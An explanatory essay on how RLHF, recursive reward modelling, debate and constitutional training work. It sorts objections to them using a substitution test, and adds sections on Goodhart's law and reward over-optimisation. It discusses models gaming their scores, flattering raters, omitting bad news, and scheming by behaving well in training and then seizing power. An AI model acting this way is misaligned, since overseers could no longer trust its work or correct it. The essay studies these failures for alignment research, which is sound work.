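# Which objections to AI alignment methods are specific to one method, and which apply to all outcome-based training

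## How the four methods train a model

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that this goal is different from following a user's instructions safely. A model can be very good at predicting text but poor at following instructions safely, so developers add a second stage, post-training, in which they reinforce some kinds of output and discourage others.

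Reinforcement learning from human feedback, recursive reward modelling, debate, and constitutional methods are four methods for that second stage, and each has drawn many objections. Some objections concern a part that only one method has, while others would apply to any method that trains a model on scores for what it produces. Sorting them requires knowing how much the four methods have in common, and they share most of their parts.

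### The shared loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes how it trains models with reinforcement learning. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and rates them. It then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, and repeats the process with the slightly changed model.

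The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The *evaluator* is whatever scores those outputs, which can be a person, another AI model, or a program that checks answers. Training needs far more scores than people have time to give, so developers often train a *reward model* to predict the evaluator's judgements and score outputs in its place. Each update makes a small change to the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

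Most current versions of the loop share one objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the policy π's response, and *r* is the score. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for differing from π_ref, the model before reinforcement learning began. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. If the policy is ten times as likely as π_ref to write a response, the penalty for that response is about 2.3 times β.

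The weight β therefore controls how much the scores can change the model. If one response scores a point higher than another, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e^(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps raising an imperfect score after the score has stopped tracking quality.

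One request can show who or what evaluates the output in each method. Suppose a user uploads a 40-page safety report on a chemical plant and asks for a summary. According to a paragraph on page 31, two pressure-relief valves failed inspection. The policy writes a one-page summary, which someone or something then has to score.

### Human feedback

The most familiar method is to ask people which of two summaries they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from preferences to 2011, when two research groups independently introduced what they called preference-based reinforcement learning. The standard modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots.

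Christiano and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and say which showed the better behaviour. A typical judgement took three to five seconds. The policy acted and learned from predicted rewards while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model was updated to fit their comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had an obvious formula. This early version had no penalty for drift. Instead, the researchers kept collecting fresh comparisons throughout training, and found that this prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

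The reward model learns to score items from people's comparisons, using a model of choice much like the Elo ratings of chess players. The gap between two items' scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. In the version now common for language models, a one-point gap means a predicted 73% chance, and a two-point gap means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

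Ouyang and colleagues carried the method over to general instruction-following in a model called InstructGPT. They hired a team of 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the language model learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This set had about 33,000 prompts.
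3. The policy wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning raised the scores. No person labelled anything in this step.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. The reward model used to train it predicted contractors' preferences only roughly. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70%.

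In the chemical plant example, a contractor ranks two or more summaries, perhaps with the report open alongside. Developers train the reward model on many such rankings, covering many documents. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each new summary, and no person reads most of the summaries that shape the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into the same parts (collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy), which is useful because an objection usually applies to one of them. Some developers merge the last two parts, using algorithms that adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. Wang and colleagues treat those algorithms as closely related to the standard method.

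### Recursive reward modelling

A contractor who has twenty minutes to judge a long document may not get to page 31. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) discusses harder cases, such as machine code, corporate networks, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where an unaided person cannot judge the result at all. It proposes keeping the human judge and the reward model and adding helpers.

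Developers first use ordinary reward modelling to train a model, A₁, on a task narrow enough for people to judge without help. A₁ then helps people evaluate the work of a second model, A₂, on a broader task. A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. The help can consist of summarising large quantities of data, solving a sub-problem that the person has separated out, or even interpreting the internals of the model under evaluation. In one of the proposal's examples, a model runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second model reviews whether the experiments were sound and whether the text reports them accurately.

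The scheme explicitly assumes, as Leike and colleagues state, that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Each helper's task must also be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. If these conditions hold and errors stay bounded from one step to the next, trust in the first model can extend step by step to later models, as in a proof by induction.

In the running example, the developer might first train two helpers. One takes a sentence from a summary and finds the passages of the report that support or contradict it. The other takes a chapter and lists the hazards it mentions. A person can check either kind of output in a few minutes, so ordinary human feedback is enough to train them. The contractor still judges the full summaries, but now with the helpers' findings. One finding is that a summary leaves out the failed valves, so the contractor marks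 that summary down. As before, a reward model learns to predict these assisted judgements and supplies the scores. Once the summariser is good enough, it can also serve as a helper, for example when a person judges a comparison of safety records across fifty plants.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) also aims to let people judge work they couldn't evaluate unaided, but here the help comes from an opposing model. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever reward one model gains, the other loses. Both debaters can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself.

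The method depends on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent can gain by exposing a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's opening move is good, but if two strong programs play the game out from there, the novice can count the score at the end, and the result is evidence about the move. A debate similarly follows one line through the tree of possible arguments, with each side picking the branch where the other looks weakest. In a mathematical version, the judge is a fast algorithm, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. If it checks one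 model's answer, it can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. A debate between perfect players lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is widely believed to be much larger and that covers everything a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since neither people nor trained models resemble the idealised players.

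"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

For long documents, the proposal also lets debaters reveal short extracts from the source or from either answer, so the judge never has to read the whole text. In the chemical plant example, each debater offers a summary. The second debater points out that the first summary omits the failed valves and shows the paragraph from page 31. The first might reply with a line from page 36 recording that engineers replaced both valves within the week, and the judge then has to decide whether the omission still matters. The debater that wins the exchange gets the reward. Because human time is scarce here too, Irving and colleagues suggest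 that a reward model could learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most debates. After training, the model can skip the debate and give the user only its opening answer.

### Constitutional methods

Recursive reward modelling and debate give the human judge more help. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead removed people from one part of the judging. Working at Anthropic, they trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for harm. Instead, a model applied a "constitution" of 16 short principles, which they describe as fairly ad hoc.

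The method has a writing stage and a scoring stage. In the writing stage, a model that already follows instructions receives a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, and it usually produces one. The developer then instructs it to criticise the response using a given principle and rewrite it to remove the fault. The model does this four times, each time with a randomly drawn principle. The developer then trains a fresh copy of the underlying language model to imitate the revised responses.

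In the scoring stage, the resulting model writes pairs of responses. The developers then give a separate model, the feedback model, a multiple-choice question asking which response in each pair better satisfies a given principle. They record the probability it assigns to each option, which preserves how close the comparison was, and train a reward model on the results. From there the procedure is the same as with human feedback. Bai and colleagues still used human comparisons, combining about 135,000 of them for helpfulness with about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness. In their tests, crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

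In 2022, a harmless summary request would have fallen on the human side of that division. A developer could still write principles for summaries, such as "Choose the summary that least understates the dangers in the source." The model would draft its page on the chemical plant, point out in its own critique that the draft omits the failed valves, and add them. Later, the feedback model, rather than a person, would compare pairs of summaries under that principle, and the reward model would learn from its choices.

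### Automatically checked answers

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is a useful comparison because a program evaluates the model's output, rather than a human judge or a reward model. Wang and colleagues describe this program as a checker that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or a set of tests that code must pass. The score is typically pass or fail.

A program of this kind cannot distinguish a good summary of the safety report from a bad one. The developer has to change the request into a question with a definite answer, such as "How many pressure-relief valves failed inspection?", and store the correct answer, two, in advance. The policy reads the 40 pages, reasons at any length, and gives a number, which scores one point if it matches the stored answer and zero otherwise. People still choose the questions and write the checker, but no one's opinion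 of the response affects the score. This method is a good control case because it still has a policy, a score and an update. An objection that also applies here cannot be specific to human judges or learned reward models.

### What laboratories use now

Released models now typically learn from several evaluators. OpenAI's 2025 account lists reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published specification of model behaviour, and liked by users. An update that OpenAI later withdrew had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

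Constitutional training is also in production, though the method has changed since the 2022 version. Anthropic has used it for its Claude models since 2023, and in January 2026 it replaced the list of separate principles with a long document that explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Claude now uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's current mixture of synthetic documents about the constitution, example conversations that show the model acting on it, and varied reinforcement learning tasks. The documents and example conversations lie at least partly outside the loop described above, because the model learns from them by imitating text and receives no score for its own output.

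Anthropic still uses human preferences in training. Kutasov and colleagues mention the company's preference model for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks, and its August *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning.

Debate is still a research programme. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might one day use debate training to argue that a system is safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, produced in collaboration with Australia's AI Safety Institute, appeared in September 2026. No leading laboratory appears to have said publicly that it trains a released model by debate, or by recursive reward modelling in the full form Leike and colleagues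 proposed.

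## What outcome-only supervision means and how to sort an objection

Researchers use "outcome-based training" in at least three senses. One includes debate but excludes training on people's ratings of a chatbot's replies. Another includes both, and a third also includes methods whose inventors offer them as alternatives to outcome-based training. Readers therefore can't tell which methods an objection to "all outcome-based training" applies to unless the term is defined.

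### Final answers and intermediate steps

In work on mathematical reasoning, the outcome is the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, call an approach outcome-based if it supervises only the final result, and process-based if it supervises each step of the reasoning, including the last. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both rewards, which in simplified notation are

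$$R_{\text{outcome}}=\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer passes}], \qquad R_{\text{process}}=r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_T$$

Here *r*₁ to *r*_T are the scores for the *T* steps of a solution. The outcome reward is one if the answer passes and zero if it fails. The process reward is the sum of these scores, with each step judged in light of the steps before it. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step four but reaches the right number by luck, it earns full marks under the outcome reward and loses marks under the process reward.

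Uesato and colleagues compared outcome-based and process-based training on grade-school word problems. Models that learned from final answers got about as many answers wrong as models that imitated human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). But a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Among problems with correct final answers, the best model trained directly on final-answer correctness made a mistake in its steps 12.4% of the time, against 3.8% for the best process-based method.

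The line between outcome and process supervision is less sharp than the formulas suggest. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right. Its predictions agreed more closely with people's step-by-step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, and training a policy against it cut the rate of hidden mistakes to 5.5%. They warn that the effect may be particular to their dataset, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar. A small model checked worked solutions, judging each step and then the final answer, but it was rewarded only for its verdict on the answer. After training on about 3,200 solutions, it was better at finding faulty steps than every other trained step-checker in the comparison. This is probably because checking the steps carefully helps a model judge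 the answer, so rewarding the verdict on the answer also reinforces the checking.

All four alignment methods use outcome supervision. A contractor ranks whole summaries, a debate judge gives one verdict on a whole exchange, and a constitutional feedback model compares finished replies. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists human feedback among the methods that rely solely on outcome-level rewards.

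### Observed consequences and foresight

"Outcome" can also mean what happens after the model acts. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) gives the example of an AI that advises a business. A developer could train it on the returns from its trades, product launches and hires, which would favour decisions that look good in hindsight. The developer could instead train it to imitate decisions that a supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers good beforehand. The returns are a *consequence-based reward*, and the supervisor's advance judgement is *foresight approval*.

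A reward can also depend on consequences because ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with scores that arrive later. For example, the policy might summarize the 40-page report on the chemical plant in two steps, first writing a checklist of what a good summary should cover and then writing the summary. A rater scores the checklist, and later scores the summary against it. If training credits the checklist with both scores, the policy can gain by writing a short checklist that is easy to satisfy.

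Giving each step its own score does not prevent this. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced the same failure in a model that wrote the tests for its own code. Their remedy is to stop counting later scores towards earlier steps and to base approval on foresight. They treat dependence on outcomes as a scale. At one end, an overseer considers how they would finish the task themselves and approves the steps that would help. At the other, the overseer lets the whole task run in the real world and passes the final reward back as "approval", which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

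Having a person compare two chatbot replies is close to the foresight end. The rater reads each reply before anybody acts on it, and the reply ends the task, so no later step contributes to its score. Constitutional training also compares single replies. But human feedback doesn't always work this way. The simulated robots that learned from human comparisons in 2017 acted over many time steps, and the algorithm maximised their predicted rewards over time.

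Debate is harder to classify. The judge of a debate about the safety report never observes what the summary does to the plant, so the verdict looks like foresight. But within the debate, the reward for a debater's opening statement depends on everything both sides say afterwards, so a debater can learn to set a trap in one turn and use it three turns later.

### Visible behaviour and internal workings

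The broadest contrast is in what information the reward can use. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions, behaviour or the state of the world. Examples include a game score and a reward model that rates a chatbot's text. Byrnes says that almost every reward in the research literature fits this definition. One exception is the "curiosity" reward, which rewards an agent for novelty and so depends on what the agent has already learned. A plainer name for a behaviorist reward is *behaviour-only reward*.

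Step-by-step scores are usually behaviour-only rewards too. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), Byrnes points out that each step a model prints is the outcome of computation nobody sees. Byrnes also found that people meant different things by "process-based". Stuhlmüller and Byun want to limit the unseen computation between steps. The writer Holden Karnofsky had described a version in which an AI could brainstorm for five hours without any human being able to follow it, as long as it had no contact with the outside world and people judged the email it proposed without sending it.

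All four methods reward visible behaviour, with one possible exception in recursive reward modelling, whose proposal allows helpers that interpret the internals of the model under evaluation. The table classifies each method and includes automatically checked answers for comparison.

| Method | Score attaches to | Consequences or foresight | Reward can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback on single replies | Finished reply | Foresight | Visible behaviour |
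| Recursive reward modelling | Finished work | Foresight for a single output, consequences for longer tasks | Visible behaviour, unless helpers inspect internals |
| Debate | Whole exchange | Consequences, within the debate | Visible behaviour |
| Constitutional methods (scoring stage) | Finished reply | Foresight | Visible behaviour |
| Automatically checked answers | Final answer | Neither observed effects nor foresight for a single answer, consequences for longer tasks | Visible behaviour |

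*Outcome-only supervision*, in the broad sense, means training on a score for a finished output or its results, with no score for how the model produced it. Every method in the table fits this definition. An objection to consequence-based reward applies to fewer methods and does not apply to most chatbot rating. Byrnes in effect makes this distinction, arguing that today's human feedback resembles the MONA set-up and that this resemblance limits long-term power-seeking. An objection to behaviour-only reward applies to every method in the table and also to most process supervision.

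### Shlegeris's two distinctions

*Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Shlegeris, 2022) is an earlier attempt to separate such arguments. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought people were merging several questions, including two about who gives the feedback.

Shlegeris thinks that building a very powerful AI system using feedback from unaided humans would probably, though not certainly, go badly. He calls this the baseline scheme of a developer who "didn't really try much at all". But he thinks a good plan could include fine-tuning a model on an overseer's evaluations, where the overseer might be a person with AI assistance. He expects good plans to use such feedback much as they will use backpropagation, the standard algorithm for working out how to adjust a network's parameters,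 and he would not call either one an alignment plan in itself.

Shlegeris agrees there is a real concern that the broad approach is dangerous because it selects for models that merely look aligned. But he says he knows of no compelling alternative, since training on a reward signal is "basically all of machine learning". His reply defends training on any reward signal, including signals that don't come from an overseer in the ordinary sense, such as the output of a program that compares an answer with a stored number.

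Shlegeris also divides the objections to unaided human feedback into two groups. *Oversight problems* arise because the overseer either doesn't know whether an action is good, and so can't select for good actions, or is wrong about it, and so actively selects for deception. *Catastrophe problems* remain even when the feedback is perfect. A model waiting for a chance to seize power could behave well and earn excellent scores throughout training, then act when the chance comes.

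*Compendium of problems with RLHF* traces this division to Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can collect new data and retrain before mistakes add up to serious harm. He argues that a good objective is then nearly all that alignment requires. Suppose that ρ is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the delay before retraining takes effect, and *T* is the number of decisions. With a perfect objective, the total loss compared with an aligned model should grow no faster than

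$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

If ρ and *k* are 1 and we ignore the constant factor, the total loss is at most 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Standard mathematics supports a bound of this kind for convex problems, where any local minimum is also the best solution overall. Christiano argues only informally that it should carry over to neural networks. The bound is useless if a single decision can cause a catastrophic loss, because ρ is then enormous, so even perfect feedback doesn't solve the catastrophe problems.

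### The substitution test

Shlegeris's division rests on a thought experiment in which the feedback becomes perfect and nothing else changes. We can also imagine changing other parts of the training loop. In this *substitution test*, we state the failure that an objection predicts, replace one part of the loop at a time, and ask whether the failure would still happen.

1. Put a flawless judge in place of the fallible one. The new judge sees the same visible output and always knows how good it is. If the failure disappears, it comes from mistakes in evaluation, and every method with a fallible evaluator is exposed to it.
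2. Reward approved steps in place of results. The judge scores each step in advance, and no later score counts towards it. If the failure disappears, consequence-based reward is responsible.
3. Let the reward use the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. If the failure disappears, behaviour-only reward is responsible.
4. Train the model with each of the other three methods. If the failure disappears under all of them, it is specific to the method under attack.

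A failure that persists after every replacement belongs to a fifth class, problems that affect any system learning from finite data. A summariser that learned only from typed English reports may do badly on a scanned Finnish one. A better judge of the English summaries would not help, and neither would a different method trained on the same documents.

In the second replacement, the judge has to stay as fallible as before, or we would mistake the benefits of better judging for benefits of approving steps. This mistake is easy to make because feedback on steps sounds more trustworthy than feedback on results. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that the models that score reasoning steps are also learned, so they can be biased or badly calibrated, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

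Some failures disappear under more than one replacement. For example, a debater might stall until the exchange reaches its length limit. A flawless judge would recognise the stalling, but the objection is still specific to debate because the other methods have no exchange to stall. Rater fatigue remains a problem when debate or recursive reward modelling replaces human feedback, but largely disappears under constitutional scoring. The objection therefore applies to any method that relies on human judges, but not to all fallible evaluators.

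### The missing valves

Suppose the policy omits the failed valves from its one-page summary. The contractor, who has twenty minutes, never reaches page 31 and prefers this summary to a more alarming one. After many such rankings, the reward model gives high scores to reassuring summaries. A critic concludes that human feedback trains models to hide bad news.

A flawless judge would know about the valves and give the summary a lower score, so the policy would lose reward for leaving them out, at least on reports like those in training. This is strong evidence that the failure comes from evaluation.

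The answer is less obvious when approved steps replace results. The policy might now write notes on each chapter, select the important ones, and draft the summary, with the contractor approving each step. A contractor who has time to check five pages of notes against five pages of report will probably notice the missing valves, but one who only skims each set of notes will still miss them. The improvement comes from giving the contractor less to check at a time. The original summary was a single action with no later scores to credit, so there was no consequence-based reward to remove.

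Access to the policy's internals would help in some cases. If the policy represented the valves as important but left them out anyway, a tool that reads those internals could show this, and the developer could then penalise the omission even though the contractor missed it. The tool would find nothing to penalise if the policy never represented the valves as important.

The other methods would catch this omission more often, because each adds something the hurried contractor lacks: an opposing debater, a helper that lists hazards, or a feedback model that can read all 40 pages. But the debater might also miss the paragraph, the helper might not recognise a technical phrase as a failed inspection, and the feedback model might share the policy's blind spots. Each method makes the error less likely without removing its cause, so the critic's objection applies to all fallible evaluators, although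 human feedback from a hurried contractor may well be the worst case.

### Gaming the score

Some objections, such as "models learn to game their scores", need to be split before the test can classify them. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, none of them enough alone.

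Flattery can work in a single step: a reply that tells the rater what they want to hear is rewarded immediately. Foresight approval doesn't help, because the rater approves of the flattering reply in advance. This part of the objection therefore belongs with the objections about fallible evaluators.

Writing an easy checklist is a multi-step strategy. A flawless judge would remove the incentive for it by marking down the summary that leaves out the valves. Rewarding each step by approval would also remove the incentive, even with the original rater, because the checklist would no longer gain reward from the summary that follows. This part of the objection therefore belongs to two classes, fallible evaluation and consequence-based reward, and a developer can address it by improving the evaluation or by changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might still write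 easy checklists for some other reason.

The split also affects which developers have to answer each version of the objection. A developer who trains a chatbot only on ratings of single replies should worry about flattery. The multi-step version becomes relevant when they start training the model to carry out long tasks.

### Where the test is weak

Changing one part of the loop can change another. Breaking the summary into steps made the contractor's job easier, so it changed the evaluator too. Similarly, access to internals introduces another fallible evaluator, the tool that reads them. A policy rewarded through that tool could learn internal workings that the tool misreads.

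How an objection is sorted can also depend on the argument behind it. Two arguments about scheming predict much the same behaviour, but the first replacement, a flawless judge, affects them differently. Byrnes blames scheming on behaviour-only reward, which can punish a model for getting caught without teaching it to dislike the misbehaviour. This argument needs some misbehaviour to go unpunished, so a flawless judge would undercut it. In Shlegeris's argument, the model lies in wait and does nothing wrong during training, so even a flawless judge would have nothing to catch.

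The flawless judge may also be impossible, even in principle. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute the perfect objective in his argument, since the best decision may depend on facts that produce no feedback for years. Byrnes thinks it impossible to catch every case of misbehaviour, however subtle. In the safety report example, a judge who always knew how much space the report should give the valves would need to know whether they would fail. So an objection can belong to the evaluator class and still have no complete remedy. Developers can only improve their judges, and how much that helps depends on how strongly training selects for behaviour that exploits the remaining errors.

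## Optimising an imperfect score

Training on a score selects for good work, but also for any error that raises the score. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives both that version and the popular one: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. If a model is over-optimised, it still scores well on new examples, but the score no longer reflects what people want.

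Nothing in this argument depends on who or what produces the score. The amount of damage depends on what the errors look like.

### Quality plus error

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If we pick a response with score *s*, quality and error have contributed equally on average, so its expected quality is *s*/2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a more general formula. With both averages at zero, it is

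$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With a worse judge, whose errors have a variance of four, expected quality falls to *s*/5. The developer gets lower quality than the score indicates, but a higher score still means better work on average.

This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are rare but not astronomically rare. The last column below replaces the normal error with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavy tails.

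| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | about 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | about 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | about 0.2 |

If errors are normally distributed, a response that scores 20 most likely got 10 from quality and 10 from error. If errors are heavy-tailed, one enormous error is far more likely than any such split, so the response is probably of average quality. More generally, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, expected quality falls back to its average as the score rises without limit.

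One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the post that became that paper, objected to the word "catastrophic" because the developer started with average quality. The reply conceded that independent error cannot push expected quality below average. Optimisation can make the work worse than before only if quality and error are related.

### When a higher score means worse work

Joar Skalse and colleagues studied this possibility in 2022, calling a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in strictly the opposite order from the true reward. Hackability is very hard to avoid. According to the summary of their theorem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a proxy is unhackable only if it puts policies in the same order as the true reward, apart from trivial cases.

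A judge can rank every response correctly and still give the worse of two policies a higher average score. Suppose three summaries have true qualities of 10, 5 and 0, and a judge scores them 10, 6 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle summary has a higher average score than one that writes the best summary 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time (6 against 5.5), but a lower average quality (5 against 5.5). The theorem only shows that such a pair of policies exists, and training may never move from the better policy to the worse one.

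Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a reason why it might. According to a commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, their 2020 model assumes that people care about several features of the world, that improving any of them uses up a limited budget, and that the proxy leaves some of them out. The optimiser then sacrifices the omitted features. In a one-page summary, the budget is space. If the score rewards readability and coverage of every chapter but not warnings, each line about the failed valves takes space from something that earns reward.

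The commenter found this unsurprising, given the model's assumption that no change can improve everything at once. Real drafts usually contain repetition that an editor can cut without making anything else worse. Training could therefore improve both the score and the quality at first, and begin to sacrifice quality only when such improvements run out. Quality would then rise before falling, which is the pattern researchers have measured.

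### What the drift penalty limits

The usual protection is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. We can derive its effect by moving the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

Dividing the denominator by its total over all responses, *Z*(*x*), turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The objective is then a constant minus β times the divergence of π from π*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal, so the best policy is

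$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. They also point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. This loss of variety would happen even with a perfect reward.

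The formula gives the score advantage a hack needs to overcome the penalty. Suppose a hack starts at one response in a billion and all other responses score about the same as each other. To make up half the policy's output, the hack has to outscore them by β times the natural logarithm of a billion, or about 20.7β. That is 10.4 points when β is 0.5 and 2.1 points when β is 0.1. The penalty doesn't depend on quality, so it suppresses an equally rare but excellent summary just as much.

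A penalty on KL divergence can fail completely when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Suppose one response in a million has a score of 1,000 because of an error, and the policy raises its frequency to one in a hundred. The average score rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08. The other 99% of responses are unchanged, so average quality barely moves. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average scores with almost no divergence and no gain in quality, though they do not claim that training would usually find them. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* mentions a later result by Cassidy Laidlaw that gives a guarantee using the chi-squared divergence instead, which would be about 100 in this example. The drawback is that the policy can never become much more likely than its starting model to do anything,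 including anything good.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, and the best they found would have added less than 0.03 points to the average score at a divergence of about 13. They proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty increases quality without limit. Because others have observed quality falling, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is false.

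I find that plausible, as do several critics of the model. One gives the example of a human expert judging a research proposal. The expert's errors may look random for ordinary proposals, but not for one containing extremely skilful manipulation.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

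Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to its starting value at *d* = *a*/*b*. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to *n* = 1,000, and that form then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

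Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. The drift penalty worked like stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and Lambert writes that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance.

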